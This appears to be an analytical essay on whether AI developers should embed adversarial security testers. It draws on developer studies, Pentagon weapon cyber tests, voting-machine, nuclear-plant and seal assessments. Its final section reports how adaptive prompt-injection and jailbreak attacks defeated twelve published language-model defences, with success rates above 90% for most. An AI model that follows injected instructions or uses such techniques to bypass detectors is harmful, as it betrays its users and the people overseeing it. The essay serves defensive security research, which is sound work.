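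Oliveira and colleagues recommend separate teams for functionality and security, with a group whose main task is to work out how an adversary could exploit the code. But they also warn that hiring one expert who knows both security flaws and programming languages may not help much, because experienced developers still have blind spots. Their data don't support either conclusion very well, because they didn't compare teams and their experienced developers weren't security experts.

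Brun and colleagues found that Java developers who scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and imagination, solved more of the blind-spot puzzles. That would fit the idea that some people are naturally good at finding loopholes, and Johnston's advice to recruit them. But they found no such effect in Python, so these results don't justify giving job applicants personality tests.

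### What happens when reviewers look for flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested attention directly by asking 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of Java that register new users of a web service. The code had two planted flaws. It wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file if the database reported an error, and it scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

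The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group received no special instructions. The second received a definition of a vulnerability and a request to look for security issues. The other two received the same request plus a checklist. One checklist had 22 general questions, and the other had seven questions that all applied to this code. Both checklists covered the two planted flaws.

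| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a tailored checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues say that reviewers asked to look for security issues were eight times more likely to find a flaw. This figure is an odds ratio, so it sounds larger than the difference in success rates. Without the request, reviewers found 12% of the flaws they could have found. With it, they found 54%, about four and a half times as many, which is still a large effect for a short instruction. Years of professional experience had no detectable effect in this study either.

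The reviewers' explanations fit the results. Only one person in the first group noticed the password in the log, and that person worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Nine others in the group said they had been focusing on something other than security. Three people said that finding the weak scrambling wasn't their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment. That assumption is reasonable at a company with a security team, but it may be a drawback of having one, because developers who expect an expert to catch the flaws may stop looking for them.

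The same thing happens when people write code. Braz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, in which 40 students wrote a program that stores passwords. None of the 20 students who were told nothing about security stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 who were explicitly asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security.

These results support a very cheap alternative to an embedded expert. The email assistant's team could add one line to its review form asking each reviewer to look for ways a stranger could misuse the change. However, the reviewers in the experiment examined only one piece of code, and the request probably made them expect to find a flaw. A developer who has read the same line on the forms for 300 harmless changes may no longer notice it. Ivory and colleagues cite earlier research in which the benefit of such prompts often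 faded quickly. The code also had no other planted defects, so the experiment can't show which ordinary bugs people overlook while concentrating on security.

An adversarial practitioner doesn't need the reminder, but neither does a developer who spends every Friday on nothing except security reviews.

More surprisingly, the checklists didn't help, even though they pointed to the flaws in the code. Several reviewers had seen a flaw before they reached the item about it. Others didn't know enough to use the item, including one who had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. This fits Johnston's complaint that people with a checklist stop thinking, but the experiment was too small to rule out a benefit. For the password flaw, the estimate and its standard error imply that the general checklist could have done anything from more than halving the odds of detection to almost quadrupling them.

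While preparing the task, the researchers also asked two security engineers, with five and two years of experience, to read the code before looking at the checklist. Both engineers found both flaws. Among developers who had been asked to look for security issues, 28% would find both flaws if finding one made no difference to the chance of finding the other, and two developers picked at random would both succeed about 8% of the time. If everyone who spots the harder flaw also spots the easier one, the chance that both developers succeed rises to 21%. So the engineers were probably better than a typical developer who is looking for security flaws, but two people are far too few to say by how much.

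### Rewards for more secure code

Developers may also neglect security because they aren't rewarded for it. Rass, Pinzger and colleagues tested this in *Security Incentivization* (2026) with 84 students at the University of Klagenfurt, who spent a semester building multiplayer Android games in 14 teams. Eight teams could earn up to 20 bonus points, enough to raise a student's mark by one full grade, by reducing the number of issues per line of code that three automated scanners found. The other six could earn the same points for general code quality. Both groups saw the scanner reports, so any difference between them should come from the reward and not from the information in the reports.

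The teams with the security bonus had a median of 0.05 issues per line, against 0.08 for the others. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But the back-ends of the games, which run on a server, had far fewer issues per line than the front-ends, which run on the phone. Once the researchers accounted for this, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

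The timing is a more serious problem. The teams with the security bonus already had fewer issues at the end of the first of three development periods, before anyone could earn a bonus. In the paper's own model, their back-ends had about a third as many issues as those of the other teams. The students knew that a bonus was coming, so some may have started early. But the bonus was for improving on that first count, which gave them no reason to make it low. The two groups probably differed from the start, perhaps because they mostly had different instructors.

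It's also doubtful that most of these issues were security flaws. A density of 0.05 means one issue in every 20 lines, which would be an extraordinary number of real vulnerabilities. One of the three scanners, Detekt, is a general code-quality tool for the language Kotlin. Two of the four student projects in a pilot used Kotlin, and Detekt produced 136 of the 168 findings in those two. Rass and colleagues included such findings because, they argued, poor code can become insecure later. That may be true, but a developer rewarded for a low count will fix whatever the scanner counts, and none of the scanners would have flagged an email assistant that follows instructions from strangers.

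So this experiment is weak evidence that rewards improve scanner results, and it leaves open whether they reduce real vulnerabilities.

### Contests in which teams build and attack

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2020) describes three contests in which developers were focused on security and were offered a reward. Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. First, teams wrote a program to a published specification. In one contest, they wrote the software for a cash machine and a bank that exchange messages while an attacker on the line between them tries to read or change the messages. Next, teams received one another's source code and tried to break it, and they had to prove each flaw with a working test. Finally, the builders fixed their flaws, and the organisers counted flaws resolved by the same fix as one.

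The scoring rewarded attention to security. Builders lost four times as many points for a security flaw as for an ordinary bug, and attackers gained four times as many for finding one. Teams that found the same flaw split the points, which gave them a reason to look where others didn't, as a good second reviewer does.

The contests in 2015 and 2016 had 156 teams. Most team members came from an online cybersecurity programme. These members had ten years of programming experience on average and had just completed four courses, including ones on secure software and cryptography. Their credentials were about as strong as a typical security champion's. The later contests also included university students with less experience.

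The largest difference was between programming languages. Programs in C and C++ were 11 times as likely to have a reported security flaw as programs in statically type-safe languages such as Java. Type-safe languages of this kind check that each piece of data is of the expected kind before a program runs, and they stop the program from reading or overwriting memory it shouldn't touch. Teams still had a reason to choose C or C++, because those programs ran fastest and scored well at first.

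The teams chose their own languages, so some of the gap may exist because careful teams avoided C. But some of it would remain regardless of who wrote the programs, because a type-safe language rules out a whole class of memory errors. None of these experiments found a gap nearly as large between experienced and inexperienced people. A developer that still writes exposed software in C should probably switch to a type-safe language before it hires an adversarial security expert to look for memory errors. But the choice of language is a safe default that covers only the flaws it was designed for, and it won't stop the email assistant from following a hidden instruction.

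### Whether builders make better attackers

Teams that had also built a qualifying program found significantly more security flaws in other teams' programs than teams that hadn't. Michael Hicks, one of the organisers, infers that companies may be wrong to outsource the search for flaws to separate experts. This is plausible, because someone who has just spent two weeks getting a bank and a cash machine to communicate knows which parts are difficult and which shortcuts are tempting. If he is right, companies should prefer attackers who also build software, and have them work closely with the product's developers.

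But strong teams may be good at both building programs and finding flaws. Suppose 20 strong teams find ten flaws each and 20 weak teams find four each, whether or not they have built anything. If 16 of the strong teams and four of the weak ones produce a qualifying program, the successful builders will find 8.8 flaws on average and the rest 5.2. Building would appear to help a lot, even though it had no effect in this example. Teams that completed both phases may also have been more motivated or had more free time. Years of experience seem to be a poor measure of the ability to find flaws, so adjusting for them wouldn't solve the problem.

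A fair test would randomly assign teams to build first or to spend the same two weeks practising attacks on a different system. If the builders still found more flaws, their knowledge of the system would be the likely reason.

Even then, the result would be weak evidence against outside experts. The teams that only attacked were not professional penetration testers but came from the same pool of course participants as the builders, so the contests compared amateurs with and without experience building the system. The successful builders also attacked other teams' code, so they knew the problem well but had no part in the decisions they were attacking. An outside tester who had built a few email assistants would be in the same position. The contests therefore give a company more reason to ask whether its attackers have built similar systems than whether they are employees.

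### Misunderstandings and slips

Daniel Votipka and other researchers from the contest group later examined 94 of the submitted programs and identified 182 distinct vulnerabilities. They separated simple mistakes, where the programmer had the right idea but slipped, from misunderstandings of security. Simple mistakes appeared in 21% of the programs and flaws from misunderstanding in 78%, and a program could have both.

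For example, encryption only hides what a message says, but a team might encrypt every message between the cash machine and the bank and believe that nobody can interfere. Unless the bank also checks that each message is new, an attacker can record an encrypted order to pay out $100 and send it again. The encryption would still work as it should, and a test with honest customers would pass. Parker and colleagues saw several failures of understanding among the less successful teams, which left out cryptography, used it incorrectly, relied on numbers that weren't random enough, or never checked who had sent a message.

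This is evidence against the idea that training is enough. Most of the participants had just taken a course on cryptography, knew that other teams would attack their programs, and lost points for each security flaw. The courses may still have helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison. Successful teams typically used established libraries for the cryptography, so better components can prevent some misunderstandings that someone would otherwise have to correct.

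### The explanation that fits best

A lack of general programming skill is the explanation for missed flaws that fits the evidence worst. Skill made no detectable difference to finding flaws in the three puzzle studies or the code review, and the contests showed only a non-significant trend in its favour. The evidence is too weak to say much about whether rewards matter, although the contestants were strongly rewarded for security and still wrote many insecure programs.

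Lack of attention is the explanation with the best experimental support. Braz and colleagues asked randomly chosen reviewers to look for flaws, which raised detection from 12% to 54%. It can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers who were looking for flaws still missed nearly half of them. Among those who had only been asked to look, the most common reason for missing the password in the log was overlooking it, while the most common reason for missing the weak scrambling was not knowing enough. More attention might help with the first flaw but not with the second, and it wouldn't help a contestant who believes that encryption prevents replayed messages.

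The best explanation is therefore lack of attention, followed by lack of specific knowledge about how things fail. The person from the bank had both the attention and the knowledge, because the employer's warnings taught staff what to look for and kept reminding them. This knowledge is much narrower than experience or a general interest in cybersecurity, which may be why the questionnaires didn't detect it. Knowledge of the system itself may matter too, but the contest results don't separate its effect from that of team strength.

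If this is right, the case for an embedded expert is weaker for flaws that developers would recognise once they looked, because asking them to look costs a company almost nothing. The case is stronger for flaws that developers miss even when looking, provided the expert would recognise them. None of these experiments measured whether an expert would. Measuring it would require giving three groups equal hours with the design of something like the email assistant: developers asked to look for attacks, outside attackers, and attackers who have already spent a month with the team. The researchers would then count the serious flaws that only one group found.

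## Attack tests in weapons, voting, nuclear and physical security

The experiments on programmers included almost no professional attackers. The US military has employed them for years to attack its own weapon systems, and other American bodies have done the same with voting machines, nuclear plants and cargo seals. Nobody gave a control group of developers the same task, so these tests can't show how much better the attackers were than developers. But they show what practised attackers find in real systems that others considered sound, and how the people in charge reacted.

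### What the Pentagon's testers found

The fullest public account is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Test teams from the armed services carried out the attacks, overseen by the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). GAO's auditors read the teams' reports on selected systems from 2012 to 2017 and interviewed officials, including those at nine programme offices, which manage the development of particular weapons. The tests came late in development, when the Pentagon was deciding whether to put a system into service.

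Nearly all the major systems tested in those years had flaws that could have prevented them from carrying out their missions. GAO gives no exact count and names no weapons, because the details are classified, but it describes some of the attacks. Two testers got into one system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, and could watch their screens live and manipulate the system. One team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

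Most of the attacks took little skill. Several systems ran commercial or open-source software with its default password, which the testers looked up online. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official objected that such times are a poor measure of security, since the difference between hours and days matters little to an attacker with months to work. Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people with physical access to the equipment, such as a visitor touring a ship.

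Operators often didn't notice the test attacks. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected, and another went undetected even though it deliberately made its activity easy to spot. When a team rebooted a system to simulate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system crashed all the time. In another test, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but people had stopped looking at it because it was always red.

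Because these attacks were so easy, they are weaker evidence for hiring experts than they first seem. A developer asked to check for default passwords would find them, and so would a cheap scanner. In the code-review experiment, simply asking people to look for security problems had a large effect, and it seems that nobody had asked for such a check on many of the weapon systems.

Programmes also didn't always fix the flaws that testers found. In one test, the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from a previous assessment, and the testers used the same flaws to take control again. Officials told GAO that they had worked out a solution but that it had not been implemented because of a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had already reported.

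If a weapons programme fixes 5% of the flaws it knows about, an expert who finds 20 new ones will lead to one more fix. Raising that share to 50% would fix ten of every 20 flaws already known, without hiring anybody. An AI developer with a long list of unfixed flaws is in a similar position, and its next security hire should probably be someone who can fix them.

### Access rules with readable passwords

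One of the weapon systems had role-based access control, which limits each user to the information and functions their job requires. For example, a mechanic might be able to read maintenance records, while only an administrator could create accounts or change settings.

However, messages inside the system were unencrypted, including those containing an administrator's username and password. An ordinary user could read these on the network and log in as the administrator. Because the username and password were correct, the access rules would then allow that user to do everything an administrator may do.

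The access rules worked the whole time, but they control only what each account may do, so they depend on nobody but the administrator using the administrator's account. Someone reviewing the rules would have found nothing wrong, and someone reviewing the encryption might have rated the readable traffic a minor problem because outsiders couldn't get onto the internal network. The danger becomes obvious only when a reviewer asks what a dishonest mechanic could do with both facts. Attackers routinely combine modest flaws this way.

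Encrypting the traffic would hide the password, though an attacker might still be able to replay the encrypted login, as in the cash-machine contest. This doesn't show that the team needed an attacker, because a platform that encrypts and authenticates all internal traffic by default would have blocked this attack even if nobody had thought of the mechanic. GAO doesn't explain why the traffic was readable. The designers may have overlooked the problem, or somebody may have known about it and decided encryption would cost too much or slow the system down.

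### Why officials thought their systems were secure

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one agency were confident but could not point to any test results, and instead listed the controls they had applied. Other officials said that controls are necessary but not sufficient, and that penetration tests reveal more about a system's security than compliance paperwork does.

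Several programme officials also thought that weapons were safer than other systems because they typically have no direct connection to the internet. But an attacker could still get in through radio signals, data exchanged with another system that is online, or a USB stick from a maintenance crew. In threat-modelling terms, these officials had left out most of the possible entry points. Experts and test officials said that programmes generally hadn't understood how many ways information flowed in and out of their systems, though this might be improving.

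It's hard to know how confident these officials really were. They were talking to auditors who report to Congress, and an official who calls their own weapon insecure may have to explain why, and perhaps lose money or time. The developers in the puzzle experiments had no such reason to sound confident, so their ratings are better evidence of what people believe. The officials' statements are more useful for showing what an organisation will accept as an answer, which apparently includes a list of controls.

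### Whether the tests were realistic

After testers broke in, some officials still doubted that the results meant much. Officials from one programme complained that the testers had received more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another said the testers had asked for details of the design, and argued that a test is unrealistic if programme staff have to point out the problem areas.

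The test organisations and the National Security Agency dismissed this. They replied that real adversaries don't face a tester's limits on time and money, and that inside information lets a short test imitate a moderately or highly capable attacker. A foreign intelligence service might spend a year learning how a weapon's network is laid out. Giving the network diagram to testers who have two weeks lets them start with the same knowledge.

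The tests did differ from real attacks in several ways, and most of the differences made things harder for the testers.

| | A determined adversary | The Pentagon's testers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Months or years | Usually days to a few weeks; 41 hours in one case |
| Knowledge of the design | Whatever it can steal or work out | Sometimes supplied by the programme |
| Methods | Up to the most advanced | Mostly simple to moderate |
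| Targets | Anything that leads to the weapon | Some contractor and classified networks off limits; industrial controls generally not attacked |

The testers also tended to look for the easiest way in rather than every flaw. DOT&E observed that longer tests generally reveal more vulnerabilities, which fits Johnston's advice to spread an assessment over a long period. Testers who fail to break in may therefore simply have run out of time.

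Still, the officials were partly right. If testers start with a diagram and a user account, their success shows what an attacker could do with those things, but not how hard they would be to get. An attack that needs a stolen design document is less urgent than one that works from a car park. The best response to the objection is to state what each attack required and then argue about whether a real adversary could obtain it, rather than call the whole test unrealistic.

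An embedded practitioner at an AI developer would face a stronger version of the same objection, because outside testers get only a few documents, while a member of the email assistant's team knows every component and its code. A product manager could dismiss almost anything the practitioner finds by saying that no stranger would know where to look. To answer the objection, the practitioner would have to repeat the attack using only an ordinary email account and what a stranger would know.

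### Overconfidence, requirements and budgets

In 2012, even a Pentagon official who knew that a weapon was easy to hack would have had little reason to do anything about it, so overconfidence was probably not the main problem.

Until a few years before GAO's report, the Pentagon's main policy on requirements didn't require programmes to include surviving a cyberattack among a weapon's most important capabilities. Those capabilities drive the design, and senior officials judge the programme by them. Many weapons therefore began with no high-level cybersecurity requirement. Some programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments by arguing that they shouldn't be evaluated against a requirement they didn't have. That was a sensible way to protect a programme's schedule, and we can't tell from it whether the people involved thought the weapon was secure.

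Fixing flaws was also slow. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days, but that fully testing an update could take months because of the system's complexity. Leaving a known flaw in place for those months may be the right decision, because a bad update to an aircraft, unlike one to an email program, can kill the crew.

Most of the programme and test offices GAO interviewed had trouble hiring or keeping staff with the right expertise. GAO cites a 2014 estimate that the best specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above the Pentagon's pay scale. Officials also said that specialists need to understand the particular radar or aircraft and the purchasing process as well as general cybersecurity. Leading AI companies can offer well above those salaries, so pay is a smaller obstacle for them, but they have the same difficulty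 finding people who know both security and the system.

*DOD Weapon System Cybersecurity* (Chitikila, 2019), a presentation for GAO, lists discounting test results and pointing to security controls among the challenges, along with requirements, pay and barriers to sharing information. The evidence fits this mix of causes. Missing requirements better explain why the weapons were insecure, because the requirements were missing before anyone had a design to be confident about, while overconfidence better explains why officials vouched for untested systems.

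The remedies also differ. An expert on the team can show colleagues that they are wrong about a system, but can't create a budget or move a deadline. If the obstacle is that nobody has to fix security flaws before launch, the company needs a rule requiring someone to fix them. Without that rule, an expert will produce reports like the one with 19 flaws still open.

### Weapon tests since 2018

The Pentagon had begun to change its rules before GAO published its report. In 2015 it revised its main requirements policy so that weapons had to keep their critical capabilities during a cyberattack, and Congress ordered an evaluation of every weapon system's cyber vulnerabilities by the end of 2019. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether these changes were working, because a weapon started under the new rules may not be tested for many years.

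DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the latest official figures. DOT&E assessed whether 12 systems would survive the threats they were likely to meet, and judged that six would, two would in part and four would not. The shortfalls were mainly in cybersecurity. In the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30%) passed.

Twelve systems are too few to establish an increase from 30% to 50%. With six passes out of 12, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The systems also change from year to year. Survival covers threats besides hacking, such as electronic jamming and chemical weapons, so these figures are not a pass rate for cyber tests alone.

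The Pentagon's networks, as distinct from its weapons, also show some signs of progress. According to Edwards (2019), in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, red teams found the networks harder to break into in fiscal 2018, although DOT&E estimated that the improvement wasn't outpacing the adversaries. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple radio attacks still caused critical disruptions to missions. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* acknowledges, in its account of 49 assessments in fiscal 2022, that the red teams were short of staff and resources, which limited how well they could imitate a hostile state.

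The case in the 2025 report that most resembles an AI product is the Air Operations Center software, which commanders use to plan and direct air campaigns. The Air Force is replacing it with a newer version, Block 20, in frequent small releases. It has continued to deploy Block 20 but is waiting to run operational tests until the software is mature enough, and it has done no cyber assessment of it. Testers assessed the older version at sites that also had Block 20, but they couldn't collect usable data on Block 20. DOT&E attributes this to operational constraints, decisions about how to administer the system, and inadequate support from the programme office. Every DOT&E annual report since fiscal 2022 has recommended assessing how Block 20 is built and distributed.

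In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered large cuts to DOT&E. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 in a month and had risen to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Posts in its cyber assessment programme fell from ten to five, then rose to nine. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because DOT&E consolidated some entries. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

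The military can also buy weapons through a faster route that skips parts of the usual process. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that, as of February 2026, DOT&E was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use the faster route to avoid legally required tests. If fewer flaws are found over the next few years, the reason may be that fewer tests were run.

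"Purple teaming", a newer practice, comes closer to embedding. Attackers work with the defenders who run the system and show them each vulnerability, which the defenders fix almost immediately. DOT&E says it has tried this at several commands and that the defenders' feedback was excellent. That is encouraging, given how long flaws stayed open in the earlier tests, but defenders can like an exercise that doesn't make their systems much safer. These defenders also run existing networks, so the exercises don't test whether an attacker would have improved the design.

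### Voting machines in California

The argument about realism came up again in 2007, when California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, asked University of California researchers to attack the certified electronic voting systems of three manufacturers, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. The manufacturers and many county election officials believed the machines were secure enough when poll workers followed proper procedures.

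The attack teams, led by the computer scientist Matt Bishop, had about five weeks and got past the security of all three voting systems. In one case they bypassed the locks and got inside a machine by removing screws. Other researchers read Diebold's source code and found that malicious software on one machine could spread to a county's central computer and from there to the county's other machines.

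The manufacturers objected that the researchers had worked in a laboratory with the source code, unlimited access and none of the safeguards of a real polling place. Bishop accepted that his teams hadn't judged how likely each attack was to succeed in an election. He added that they had run out of time before they finished exploring the weaknesses they found.

Diebold's source code had already leaked. In 2003 someone found a version of it on an open company server, and Tadayoshi Kohno, who later taught the course that Schneier praised, was among the researchers who published an analysis of it. The leak weakened the objection that an attacker would not realistically have the code. The objection about polling-place procedures was more reasonable, because seals, locked storage and paper records can stop an attack that works in a laboratory. But those procedures were also part of the defence,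 and nobody had tested them by attacking them either.

Bowen withdrew her approval of the systems in August 2007 and restored it with conditions. Counties could generally use only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine in each polling place, mainly for voters with disabilities, and had to count its paper records by hand. Most of the weapon tests led to smaller changes, probably because the official who commissioned these attacks could also ban the product. A company's own attack testers have much less power unless a senior manager gives them that authority.

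Unlike a patch, the hand count also let officials detect a wrong total without first finding the software flaw that caused it. Yudkowsky would presumably prefer this kind of fix, and a review that only counted vulnerabilities might never have led to it.

### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

Physical attack tests on nuclear plants had the opposite problem with realism. From 1991, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent small teams to stage mock assaults on American plants. The attackers tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core. The NRC had approved the plants' security plans, and the industry described the plants as some of the best-protected civilian sites in the country.

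David Orrick, the NRC official who ran the exercises, reported significant weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants (47%). By "significant" he meant that a real attack could have endangered the reactor core.

The exercises produced these results even though they favoured the defenders. The plants had months of notice. GAO's 2003 audit of the programme found that plants brought in extra guards or barriers for the exercises, that the attackers had no training in terrorist tactics, and that participants used unrealistic weapons such as rubber guns. A plant that failed under those conditions would probably have failed on an ordinary night too, but passing may have depended on guards who were there only for the exercise.

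The same reasoning applies to an AI company that tells its product team when a penetration test will happen. The team will spend the week before the test fixing whatever is easiest to find. This does some good, but a clean result then reflects the product at its most secure.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC required nuclear plants to be able to repel stronger assaults, and in 2005 Congress required mock attacks at least every three years. The industry also set up a trained, permanent team of attackers, but it chose the security firm Wackenhut to manage them. Wackenhut supplied the guards at about half the plants, so its attackers would often be testing its own guards. This gave the firm a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone cheated. Johnston prefers outside assessors in order to avoid this kind of conflict, which an AI developer's in-house attackers also face.

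Unlike the weapon tests, the nuclear exercises had mixed results, with about half the plants holding out. This helped the NRC distinguish the plants with good security from the rest, which it could not have done if every plant had failed.

### Tamper-indicating seals

Every tamper-indicating seal that Johnston's team at Los Alamos tested failed. These seals are tags, wire loops or electronic devices on a door or container, meant to show whether someone has opened it rather than to keep people out. To defeat a seal, an attacker has to open the container and then restore or replace the seal without an inspector noticing.

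The team examined 244 kinds of seal, including some used to protect nuclear material, and found a way to defeat every one. A practised person with simple tools could defeat about half of them in less than a minute. Low-tech methods also defeated the expensive electronic seals that manufacturers and users often trust most.

In the talk *How to Conduct an Adversarial Vulnerability Assessment*, Johnston (2006) turned this experience into maxims about confidence. In one about arrogance, he writes that the ease of defeating a device is "inversely proportional" to its designer's confidence, though he evidently means that more confident designers make devices that are easier to defeat. It's a good joke, but he gives no data for it. His seals couldn't provide much, because all 244 failed, and only the time and cost of each attack could show a difference between confident and modest designers.

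The seal tests also have a weakness that is mostly absent from the weapon tests. The same team, which specialised in defeating seals, picked the seals, invented the attacks and reported the results. A thief with ten minutes and no practice might well leave marks that an inspector would notice.

The changes that followed were mostly disappointing. Johnston says in the talk that simple, cheap and effective countermeasures exist for most vulnerabilities, but that organisations will be reluctant to adopt them. His team had published a paper on low-cost ways to improve seals as early as 1997. He may be exaggerating for effect, but officials responsible for the weapon system with 19 unfixed flaws also had a solution and hadn't implemented it.

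### What AI developers can learn from these tests

Reports of attack tests make attackers look more successful than they are, because a team that gets nowhere for a week is usually left out, unlike a two-person team that takes over a weapon in a day. GAO selected the systems and chose the most striking incidents, so its examples have this problem. Proportions are less dramatic. Over ten years, DOT&E judged 46 of 144 systems survivable, and 30 of Orrick's 57 plants had no significant weakness. An AI developer that hires a good attacker should expect many serious findings, but perhaps not a takeover within an hour.

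The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. Nobody gave the weapons' designers the same two weeks to break into their own system and offered them a bonus for succeeding. They would surely have found the default passwords. They might also have found the route from a mechanic's access to an administrator's, since they knew better than anyone how the messages travelled. Without that comparison, the tests support having somebody attack a system before it goes into service, but they don't show whether that person must be a specialist or a member of the team.

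Programme officials' beliefs are also an imperfect guide to what engineers believe. Many of these officials manage contracts, while the engineers who write a weapon's software often work for the contractor. Some of those engineers may have known about every flaw but had no money to fix them. At an AI company, the engineers who build the email assistant usually work near the person who decides when to launch it, so they can report problems more directly. But whoever receives the report still has to understand it. A Pentagon official named McKeown complained in May 2025 that his department publishes analyses of weapon systems without the military commands really understanding what the findings mean for their missions, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

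An AI company can often correct its software in a day, whereas a weapon may wait months for an update, so finding a flaw late is less of a problem for the company. An outside test shortly before launch is therefore more worthwhile for an AI product than for an aircraft. But a product that changes every week soon differs from the version the testers examined. The Air Force's decision to wait until Block 20 is mature would make sense if the software did not change and nobody used it in the meantime. An employee, a contractor on a long engagement or an automated system has to keep attacking an AI product as it changes.

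GAO also favours early involvement, because adding security late is harder and more expensive than designing it in. In a later review, it found that the Pentagon's policies for its largest weapon programmes still largely failed to reflect leading practices such as involving testers early. The saving is plausible, but none of the four cases measures it by comparing a system that had an attacker on the team from the start with one that didn't.

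Evidence from the weapon tests partly favours putting security experts in a central team. Experts told GAO that new systems could repeat flawed designs because their designers didn't know those designs had caused vulnerabilities elsewhere. The Pentagon classifies such findings so highly that even the officials who assess the weapons may not share details of specific vulnerabilities between programmes. A practitioner who spends all year with the email assistant's team would have a milder version of this problem, because they wouldn't see a flaw that a colleague had just found in the coding agent, while a central team would see the flaws in both products.

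But a central team that waits for an invitation will miss the people who need it most, because a programme office that already believes its weapon is secure has no reason to ask for help. The National Security Agency, which has some of the best attackers in the world, wasn't responsible for reviewing the designs of most weapon systems. Its officials said they would advise a programme that asked.

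## Attack tests of AI defences and products

Many of the Pentagon officials who vouched for their weapons could cite only a list of controls. Researchers who build defences for AI models usually have more evidence, because they attack a defence before they publish it. But they often use attacks that other people wrote earlier against other models, so a defence can pass the test and still fail against an attacker who studies it.

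### Why old attacks are an easy test

Suppose the email assistant's team collects 500 malicious emails from published research, trains its filter on 400 of them, and finds that the filter blocks 99 of the remaining 100. The team knows that the filter recognises emails like those in the collection, but a fraudster can keep rewording an email until a version gets through.

Researchers call the team's test static because nobody changes the attacks in response to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the particular defence and designs the attack to beat it. Cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows a cipher's design and has plenty of computing power, and they trust only ciphers that withstand such an attacker.

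Over about a decade of research on image classifiers, simple attack programs regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. These programs alter a picture slightly so that a model mislabels it. Training on a fixed set of altered pictures didn't help for long, and meaningful protection came only from generating new attacks throughout training. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who defend language models have mostly overlooked this history.

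### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to break its own rules. The defences are of four kinds:

- Three add text to the model's instructions. One of them, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it.

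- Three train the model on examples of attacks.

- Four use a separate model as a detector that screens what goes into or comes out of the main one.

- Two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know, such as a secret phrase that the model should still be able to repeat after reading an honest email.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. On retest, the rate was above 90% for most of the 12 defences. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%, and the other two training defences failed completely.

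Seven of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, the same set of simulated office and travel tasks, with several models. An adaptive attack counted as successful if any message in up to 800 tries made the model do what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, old attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (added text) | 28% | 99% | 47% |
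| Prompt Sandwiching (added text) | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON (secret knowledge) | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The old attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A team could therefore have added any of the seven defences to the model, measured a success rate of 0%, and wrongly credited the defence. Only the adaptive attack showed that Spotlighting probably helps this model somewhat and that PromptGuard doesn't.

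PIGuard did best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%, which would leave an email assistant hard to attack but not very useful.

The attackers in these tests had advantages that a stranger emailing the assistant wouldn't have. When they attacked a detector, they could see its confidence score after each try, and they had no limit on computing power. A stranger sees much less, and somebody may notice if they send two hundred odd messages. These rates are better read as a measure of what a patient, well-informed attacker could do than as a forecast of real attacks.

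The successful attacks didn't need many tries. The median number before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across models and defences, and the defences' developers could easily have made that many themselves. They were thinking about security the whole time, so inattention, which explained many misses in the code-review experiment, can't explain why they missed these attacks. A more important reason may be that researchers who break their own defence have nothing to publish.

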